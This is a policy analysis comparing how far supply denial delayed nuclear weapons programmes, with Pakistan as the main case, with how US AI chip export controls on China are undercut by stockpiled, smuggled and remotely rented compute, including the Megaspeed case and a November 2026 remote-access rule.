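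Export controls can do little here. They cover finished rotor tubes (the spinning part) and the electronic drives that control the motors, but most countries could make the tubes from materials that suppliers sell freely, and the British programme used hi-fi amplifiers to drive its first centrifuges.

These figures imply that a country needs about two years to develop a centrifuge, one to build 5,000 of them and one to enrich enough uranium for its first bomb. The total is roughly four years if it designs the weapon at the same time. Pakistan, the only one of the three late successes in Hymans's list to use centrifuges for its first bomb, took 18 years. Most of that time must have been due to something other than the basic difficulty of the technology.

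Kemp's evidence comes largely from countries with a good supply of engineers, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, Sweden and Italy. Many of these countries worked from technical reports that the United States released between 1958 and 1960, written by an engineer who had helped to develop the Soviet centrifuge while a prisoner of war. Their experience shows how little a competent engineering team needs, but it doesn't establish that nearly every state could assemble such a team. Kemp partly concedes this in MIT News' *3 Questions*, where he says that running a research programme is still hard, that Libya and possibly Iraq fell short in this respect, and that technology barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse.

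Kemp holds that the technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, while Hymans finds that projects slowed down in those same decades. Both can be right if organisation had replaced equipment as the bottleneck. Similarly, building the rest of the weapon later became the bottleneck for Iran.

Kemp would keep the controls because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to reach a bomb by other routes. States that have to develop the technology themselves also lose time on faults that an experienced supplier would have solved.

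Controls can also expose a programme by driving it to buy from smugglers. Western intelligence was watching Khan, and his customers' purchases revealed their programmes. By contrast, the United States learned of the Soviet Union's first centrifuge plant only some 34 years after it opened in 1957. If governments shut the smugglers down, states might instead develop centrifuges at home, where outsiders are much less likely to notice them.

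### Programmes that changed course or never started

Kemp asks whether a state can build a centrifuge despite controls, while Lisa Langdon Koch focuses on how controls affect leaders. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Koch argues that supply restrictions slowed weapons programmes and that the slower progress then affected leaders' decisions. In Koch's account, leaders decide repeatedly, rather than once, whether to speed up or turn back as their resources and the threats around them change. A refusal that delays a project by three years therefore leaves more time in which an election, a coup, a budget crisis or a better relationship with a neighbour can end it.

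If Koch is right, Kemp's engineering evidence does not settle how much denial achieves. A state may be able to replace everything that suppliers withhold and still stop before finishing, because replacing it takes longer and costs more. Hymans lists such a project as abandoned and does not record the suppliers' refusal.

South Korea's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of denying supply from the effect of politics. Its government decided in 1974 to seek nuclear weapons and negotiated with France for a small reprocessing plant. The United States threatened to withdraw its troops and its help with civil nuclear power, and South Korea dropped the purchase. This counts as denial because the plant never arrived, but Richard Cleary, in another chapter of Sokolski's volume, thinks South Korea gave it up less because of American diplomacy than because of its deep economic and military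 dependence on the United States.

Brazil was less dependent and did not yield. In 1975 West Germany agreed, despite American pressure, to sell it reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The enrichment method performed poorly, and the reprocessing plant was delayed indefinitely as costs rose. Brazil then mastered enrichment in a secret programme of its own, although it never built a bomb.

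Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why pressure can look less effective than it is. Miller finds that the threat of American sanctions has done more to deter states from starting weapons programmes than actual sanctions have done to stop existing ones. After the United States made the threat credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended on American trade or protection mostly did not start programmes. The governments that still started them had the least to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed.

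Kemp's cases fit this finding. Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb, and he suggests that many of them valued their ties with the United States and its partners more than a bomb. Diplomatic pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for their security, but not on Pakistan or Iran.

Hymans's figures cover only states that started a nuclear weapons project, so they omit what may be the largest effect of nonproliferation policy, which is deterring states from starting. But that effect comes from the threat of losing trade and protection, so it is little help in estimating how long a shortage of equipment delays a government that has already decided to go ahead.

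### Pakistan, 1972 to 1998

Pakistan is the best-documented case of a state that lost one route to the bomb and reached it by another. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power after India defeated Pakistan in 1971, and early in 1972 he told the country's leading nuclear scientists to build a bomb in three years.

Pakistan began with plutonium. It had one power reactor, a Canadian heavy-water model, but no plant to reprocess the spent fuel. According to Cleary, it opened talks with a French company in 1973, and India's test in May 1974 added urgency. In February 1976 Pakistan turned to France for a full plant. President Ford wrote to Bhutto in March asking him to reconsider, and in August the United States offered 100 A-7 combat aircraft if he gave up the plant, but Bhutto refused.

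The Carter administration ended development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 because of the French deal, two months after General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto. Under American pressure, France proposed a different process whose product would be harder to use in weapons. Pakistan rejected the proposal, and France cancelled the sale in 1978. American intelligence expected the odds of any Pakistani explosive programme to "sharply diminish".

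The forecast was wrong because Pakistan already had a second route. It was working on centrifuges before 1975, when Khan, then employed by a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. The Netherlands was party to an understanding among Western governments to keep such designs secret. That understanding had been in force since 1960, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. With the supplier information, Pakistan knew which firms to approach. Engineers from Germany, Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada also helped.

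In 1979, when the United States had enough evidence of Pakistan's enrichment programme, it cut off aid under a law aimed at countries that enrich uranium without international inspection. It also asked its allies to tighten their export controls, with little success. Pakistan had an established weapons programme in the 1980s. Hymans dates the programme's success to 1990, when he believes Pakistan had operational weapons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

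Khan's theft came three years before France cancelled the reprocessing plant, so Pakistan was already pursuing both plutonium and enriched uranium, and the cancellation left it with only enriched uranium. The common account, in which Pakistan turned to centrifuges because France refused to supply reprocessing, therefore gets the order wrong. The refusal delayed a Pakistani bomb only if plutonium would have been ready before enriched uranium, and it is uncertain whether it would have been, or by how much. The French plant was still unfinished in 1978, and both it and the reactor were subject to international inspection, so Pakistan could not easily have used them for a bomb without being caught.

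Foreign governments also found out about the centrifuge programme early enough to obstruct its purchases. Kemp accepts that this delayed the programme but did not stop it, and he does not estimate the length of the delay. He also attributes some delay to Khan's stolen drawings. They were of an advanced machine that was very hard to make, and they lacked key manufacturing details. Pakistan's engineers made so many compromises that their version performed worse than the basic model other countries had developed for themselves. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have moved faster without the drawings. If so, some of the 18 years came from Pakistan's own bad choice of technology rather than from denial.

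Comparing Pakistan with India gives a rough estimate of the delay. India took ten years, from 1964 to 1974, to reach its first explosion, eight fewer than Pakistan. That gap reflects the lost reprocessing plant, the obstructed purchases, the troublesome design and any difference in management. It also reflects India's head start, since India was the only one of the 17 states with separated fissile material within reach when it began. Denial therefore accounts for perhaps a few of the eight years, and could account for all of them only if the other causes added no delay.

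The United States also did not pursue this denial at full strength. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, remarked in 1976 that nonproliferation was not the only American objective in South Asia, and in Cleary's judgement neither Ford nor Carter used all the pressure available. Firmer action might have gained more time. The failure also mattered beyond Pakistan, because the centrifuge technology spread from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea, as *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts.

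### What the figures in years rest on

The average of 17 years for the later successes comes from three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa's was the quickest and took less time than the average early project. The average would be under 12 years without North Korea and more than 23 without South Africa.

The choice of end date matters almost as much. Pakistan's project lasted 18 years if it ended with operational weapons and 26 if it ended with a test. Hymans puts North Korea's at 29 years because he treats the 2006 test as a failure and counts to the 2009 test.

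The averages also cover only the projects that succeeded, so the figure of 17 years leaves out Libya, which spent 33 years without getting a bomb. If the unsuccessful projects had carried on, some would presumably have finished late and raised the average. But several ended for reasons that had little to do with technical progress, so nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, Iraq lost a war, and Libya traded its programme for relief from sanctions.

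The states that started after 1970 are not a fair sample either. If Miller is right, they were disproportionately states that had little to lose by displeasing the United States, and if Hymans is right, most had institutions that were bad at running large scientific projects. Such states might have been slow even if every supplier had been willing to sell, so their record is a poor guide to how long denial would delay a country with strong industry and plenty of engineers.

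Finally, the possible causes of delay overlapped in time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, suppliers tightened their rules from 1974, and over the same years the states seeking a bomb changed from mostly industrial countries to mostly developing ones. Seventeen cases are too few to separate these effects statistically. Historians can estimate the delay better for a single programme whose dates and purchases they know, such as Pakistan's, but even then only to within a range of several years.

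## Chips already held, sold lawfully or smuggled

China already had AI chips when the American controls began in October 2022, and it has kept getting more. Each chip lowers k, the factor by which denial cuts China's compute, and so shortens the delay. Nuclear suppliers have seldom faced this problem. India is the exception among Hymans's 17 states.

Analysts count chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese firms rent about a million of these in other countries. Of the roughly 1.8 million inside China, about half are Chinese designs, while lawful imports and smuggled chips make up roughly a quarter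 each. A colleague who estimated the total from the computing needs of China's AI models got almost the same figure, but both analysts trust it only to within an order of magnitude.

### What China bought before 2026

No American rule took back chips that Chinese firms had already bought, so the firms kept their existing stock each time the controls changed. Lawful purchases are the most reliable part of ChinaTalk's count because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales.

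| Chips | When China could buy them | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The A100s China held from before the controls were a large stock in 2022, though they look like a small one now. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If A100s ran at 40 per cent of that rate in practice, 20,000 of them could finish such a run in about three months, and China had roughly ten times that many. Those chips were divided among many firms, none of which had OpenAI's methods. Still, the controls came too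 late to deny China enough chips to train a model of GPT-4's level.

The controls also withheld less in their first year than they seemed to. The H800 has a slower link than the H100 but does arithmetic just as fast. That year, Chinese firms bought H800s with nearly twice the combined compute of all their A100s.

The H20's performance was reduced much further. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, so a million and a half of them equal only 224,000 H100s by that measure. The measure undervalues them for inference, where memory speed matters more, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. From late 2023 to April 2025, the American rules therefore restricted Chinese training much more than Chinese use of finished models. Sales were large throughout that period. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on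 compute*, roughly one million Nvidia processors reached China lawfully in 2024, compared with a reported 200,000 from Huawei.

### Unfinished chips in storage

Firms can also stockpile parts. The most important is the die, the piece of silicon that carries a processor's circuits, which a factory then packages with memory. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

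ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 650,000 of the 910C, which combines two dies. Together they would need 1.9 million dies, and the stock made by TSMC was large enough to supply all of them. McGuire raises the possibility that Chinese plants made few or none of these dies. If so, part of what looked like domestic production drew on an imported stock that will run out.

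Dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because memory was scarce. Since the December 2024 controls on memory, Chinese firms have relied heavily on memory they had stockpiled. Libya's centrifuge project had a similar weakness, since stockpiled components help only a state that can complete the machine.

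### Licensed H200s, and Beijing's refusal to let most of them in

In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales, which could have outweighed all earlier lawful trade. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20 and matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

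Those figures are in years of chip supply, and the effect on AI capability would be smaller. If China had about two million H100-equivalents at home and gained three million more, its compute would be 2.5 times as large. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, it would reach a given capability about six months sooner, or about 16 months sooner if its progress in methods depended entirely on its own compute.

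Actual deliveries have been far smaller. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, according to licence records released with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But an approval only permits shipment, and the entries, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

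The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. It let in no H200s until August 2026, when it admitted the first ones for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet firms had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference.

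On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were $2.4 billion, or fewer than 100,000 chips at about $25,000 each, a price typical of the H100. The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous sources, and it fits Nvidia's accounts only if the company sold far more in earlier quarters or still owns much of the stock.

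If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong provide more compute than everything China bought lawfully between 2020 and 2025. Letting them in would add about 30 per cent to the compute inside the country and let China reach a given capability a little under two months sooner. Washington had licensed H200 sales and Beijing declined most of the chips, so American denial did not cause this part of China's shortage.

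McGuire argued in 2025 that Beijing was blocking the H20 to bargain for access to a better chip. But Beijing has since restricted the better chip as well, so its motive is more likely a real wish to rely less on American suppliers. Chinese commentators now present the halt as helping to reduce that reliance. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a telecoms analyst who expects a long halt to speed the move to Chinese chips for inference.

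Demand from Chinese companies is still strong. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price. Nvidia is still selling chips that fall below the export threshold, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

### How much compute smugglers have brought in

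Nobody records smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have provided about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year and 6 per cent of the inference compute.

The most thorough estimate of chips smuggled into China, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute, not counting chips rented abroad. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of that compute.

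Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first counts chips as they leave lawful trade. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025, in indictments and investigative journalism, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to include undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light (range 10 to 80 per cent), based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

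The second method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters found between several dozen and about a hundred sellers in 2024. The volume per seller is much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate by this method is 700,000.

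The agreement between the two offers only limited reassurance, because the resale model takes its main inputs from the CNAS study. ChinaTalk also added a simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024 to reach its total of 452,000. The published estimates therefore share many assumptions and could be wrong in the same direction.

These estimates also depend heavily on a few cases. Two entries in Epoch AI's table of diverted chips, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of its total. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse several people at the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that most of the $2.5 billion did. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents on news of that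 case alone. The cases with firmer proof are much smaller, and a plea deal in one of them covers 1,776 H100s.

Trade statistics provide evidence independent of prosecutors and reporters. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling in the billions of dollars, although two countries' customs records of the same trade often disagree, and these records do not show which chips the servers contained.

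Black-market prices suggest that smugglers fall far short of meeting demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one source in AsiaOne's report. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. At these prices, smuggled chips can replace only part of the compute that the controls withhold from a Chinese developer with a fixed budget.

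### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 of the processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The 50,000 unaccounted for would be worth about $1.7 billion and equal to about 111,000 H100s in computing power, because most seem to be Blackwells. They were not necessarily smuggled, and the model behind Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

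The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out an inspection with Singaporean officials that June, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a digest of press and official sources. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls, cites reports that the department paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials, and that a decision to blacklist Megaspeed stalled for months.

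On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. Anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but the rule contains no finding that a diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

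In a written statement for a closed House hearing on 1 December, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said that Megaspeed, a customer, had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). After the hearing, a senior Democrat told reporters that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips were diverted there (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since the first concerns only Megaspeed and the second concerns Nvidia's chips in general.

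Huang says in his defence that Nvidia did not know. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has asked for the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company. Senators of both parties questioned Huang about Megaspeed at a public hearing on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

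*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in ChinaTechNews, gives two figures larger than $4.6 billion: $7.5 billion for the Nvidia shipments that Megaspeed helped to arrange, and $10 billion for restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands. It also mentions a criminal investigation by the Justice Department. The $7.5 billion covers everything Megaspeed handled, most of which may have stayed in its data centres. The $10 billion is for smuggling as a whole, and the commentary gives no source for it. Of the published figures, only the $1.7 billion corresponds to chips that Megaspeed may have lost track of.

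About two years passed between the start of the inquiry and the blacklisting, so the case shows how slowly enforcement can work, whatever the investigators conclude. Any chips that reached China in that time would still be there, and the listing can only stop further purchases.

### What smuggling is worth in months

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at home from lawful and domestic sources at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones multiplies its compute by 1.5. According to the delay formula, with the same illustrative growth rates, China would then reach a given capability nearly three months sooner, or one to five months sooner across the 90 per cent range for smuggling. If progress in methods depended entirely on China's own compute, the central figure would be seven months.

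The effect on training could be larger, because smugglers prefer the best chips. Epoch AI believes Blackwells made up about half of what they brought in during 2025. A developer that uses these chips in its largest training run gains more than the national total suggests. But Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well they work in very large clusters.

In Rhodium Group's model, the compute gap between the two countries in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if the United States closed the main routes together by stopping smuggling, enforcing limits on rented computing and withdrawing the H200 licences. In the formula, doubling the gap adds between five months and a year, depending on how heavily methods rely on compute. Stopping smuggling would account for only part of that time.

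### Why a stock of chips ages and a stock of uranium does not

A government that makes fissile material produces it at a handful of sites, accounts for it by the kilogram and rarely sells it. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. Huang said Nvidia expected to make four to five million in 2025, and they go to thousands of data centres whose contents no agency inspects. This is why the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is more than five times the lower end. A range that wide, such as 290 to 1,600 kg, would be unacceptable in an inspector's estimate of a country's highly enriched uranium.

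Small losses matter far more in the nuclear case, where inspectors cannot miss even one because 25 kg of missing uranium-235 can be enough for a bomb. By contrast, one of the larger smuggling schemes in Epoch AI's table involved about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million, which would add 0.3 per cent to the compute inside China and bring a given capability forward by less than a day. Customs officers can miss many such shipments without much consequence, provided the total stays small.

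Chips also lose their value over time. Some burn out, though ChinaTalk's count still includes them. They lose more value because everyone else's supply grows. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, a country that holds 12.5 per cent of it and gets no more chips will hold 5 per cent after one year, 2 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. The A100s that China bought before October 2022 made up most of its advanced compute at the time, but by the end of 2025 they were about 3 per cent of what it had inside the country.

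An ageing stock of chips remains useful because better methods get more out of it. Suppose a state has all the chips it wants when denial begins and gets none afterwards, but its methods keep improving threefold each year while compute elsewhere doubles each year. A capability that was one year away arrives about eight months late, and one that was three years away arrives about 23 months late. The stock therefore protects the state mainly against denial of capabilities that are nearly within reach. If its methods also stopped improving, the state would never reach the more distant ones.

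Enriched uranium does not become obsolete as chips do. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so material enriched in the 1980s would still work in a bomb today. Other countries' stocks do not make it less useful either.

Iran, for example, had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate. That contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, or slightly more than ten significant quantities. The attacks badly damaged enrichment plants that had taken decades to build, but they may not have destroyed the uranium, which a few lorries could carry. In November 2025 the agency reported that its inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for five months.

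Iran Watch estimates that a hidden plant could turn part of that stock into material for five bombs in a month or less. Until inspectors can account for the uranium, other governments have to plan for that possibility, which will not become less serious with time.

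## Renting computing power abroad

Remote access lets a Chinese developer use chips that never enter China. A customer in Beijing gets the same result from a rented data centre in Malaysia as from one nearby. Until November 2026 this was mostly lawful, even with chips that were illegal to ship to China.

Like computing power, enrichment can be bought abroad, and most countries with nuclear reactors pay foreign plants to enrich their fuel. Enriched uranium is a physical material that the supplier can refuse to ship, whereas a model trained abroad is a file. Iran bought a stake in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and, after its 1979 revolution, never received any enriched uranium from it.

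### From contract to finished model

The developer, or a subsidiary outside China, first signs a contract with a cloud company or data-centre operator to rent a number of chips for months or years. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion of such contracts with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). In Indonesia, Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which together do about as much arithmetic as 15,000 H100s.

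The developer then sends its training data abroad. A large language model might plausibly be trained on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which take up around 120 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer that in a little over a day. Video takes up far more space, but staff can carry it abroad on hard drives. Engineers in China start the training run remotely, monitor its progress and save copies of the weights along the way.

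The finished weights are much smaller than the data. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive and could be sent home over the same line in under 40 minutes.

Finally, the developer runs the model for its users, which it can do on weaker chips at home. "Train abroad, run at home" has become a common compromise among Chinese AI companies, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Caijing magazine article on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing, reprinted by 华尔街见闻. A developer can also publish the weights and let others run them. American chips and cloud services then help Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

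The best-known alleged case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's best models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand to get around the export controls, which barred Chinese companies from importing those chips.

### How much compute Chinese firms rent

ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100-equivalents comes from a simulation. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets bounds instead. The lower bound of 670,000 is close to what press reports imply. The upper bound of about 9 million allows for Chinese use of cloud compute that American AI developers have not rented. The post's main conclusion is that nobody knows how much US compute China is renting, though it treats the lower figure as more likely if the press reports are accurate.

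The table applies the delay formula to these figures, using the same illustrative growth rates as before and ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China.

| Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Time gained on a given capability | Time gained if methods depend entirely on China's own compute |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1 million | 3 months | 8 months |
| 9 million | 12 months | 31 months |

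The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also puts remote access at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. But the institute estimates China's total at 4.6 million, well above ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, so renting adds a smaller proportion and gains China less than two months. Before the November rule, it expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the total.

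As with smuggled chips, the national figures probably understate the gain for training. A company that rents a cluster abroad with three times the compute it could gather at home for its largest run reaches a given capability about seven months sooner.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to be the largest customer. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described it as the biggest client of the American cloud company Oracle. SemiAnalysis expected the two companies' largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips during 2026. That would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of the lower bound above, so either that bound is too low or the cluster is smaller than planned.

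Southeast Asia is the main location. According to the Chinese report *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (凤凰网, 2026), ByteDance is the main tenant of Bridge Data Centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and plans to expand in Thailand, Brazil and Australia. It also leases sites in Norway and works with two operators in Finland. By a count that 华尔街见闻 quotes, contracted data-centre capacity in Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, though not all of it is for Chinese customers.

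Electricity capacity gives a rough check on the number of chips rented abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that China's big internet companies lease about 4 gigawatts abroad, while *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts inside China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 4 gigawatts could run nearly 3 million of them. Much of that power must go to ordinary servers for TikTok and online shops, so a figure of about a million is plausible and 9 million is very unlikely.

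In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that chips China cannot lawfully import, whether smuggled in or rented abroad, probably make up almost half of its AI compute.

### Why the earlier controls did not cover renting

American export law covers things that cross a border, such as goods, software and technical information. A cloud customer receives the results of a calculation but not the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, and it confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did not change that position.

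By 2026 a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to receive advanced chips even in Malaysia. But a Malaysian or American company could install the same chips there and rent them to that Chinese company. Renting was illegal only in special cases, for example if the customer was on an American blacklist or used a shell company to hide its identity.

Members of Congress had seen the gap and proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access as it does exports. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and the House passed a new one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

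Kimi K3 made the issue more urgent. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August the bureau was mapping how Chinese firms lawfully rented Nvidia chips overseas. In November the Megaspeed scandal made new restrictions look likely. One large Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to reserve capacity abroad, and other companies contacted data-centre operators about doing the same. Three unnamed people gave Reuters these details, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

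### The rule of November 2026

The new rule restricts renting indirectly, by controlling chip exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies. The rule uses the term "advanced SI semiconductors" for these chips because an executive order now requires officials to write "super intelligence" instead of AI.

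The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would take more than two years to do the training calculations for GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train small models or serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a leading model.

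An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked" data centres together. Data centres are linked if they share work and data over a network and operate as one. Supplying a million H100-equivalents from separate sites below the threshold would take more than 1,300 of them.

The test is where a customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. It covers customers based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, more than 20 places in all, including China (with Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, are exempt.

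**Chips already abroad.** The owner of a data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers above the threshold after the chips arrive. Centres already doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

**The five added countries.** Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so a supplier to an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if the chips are to provide significant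 compute to a Chinese customer.

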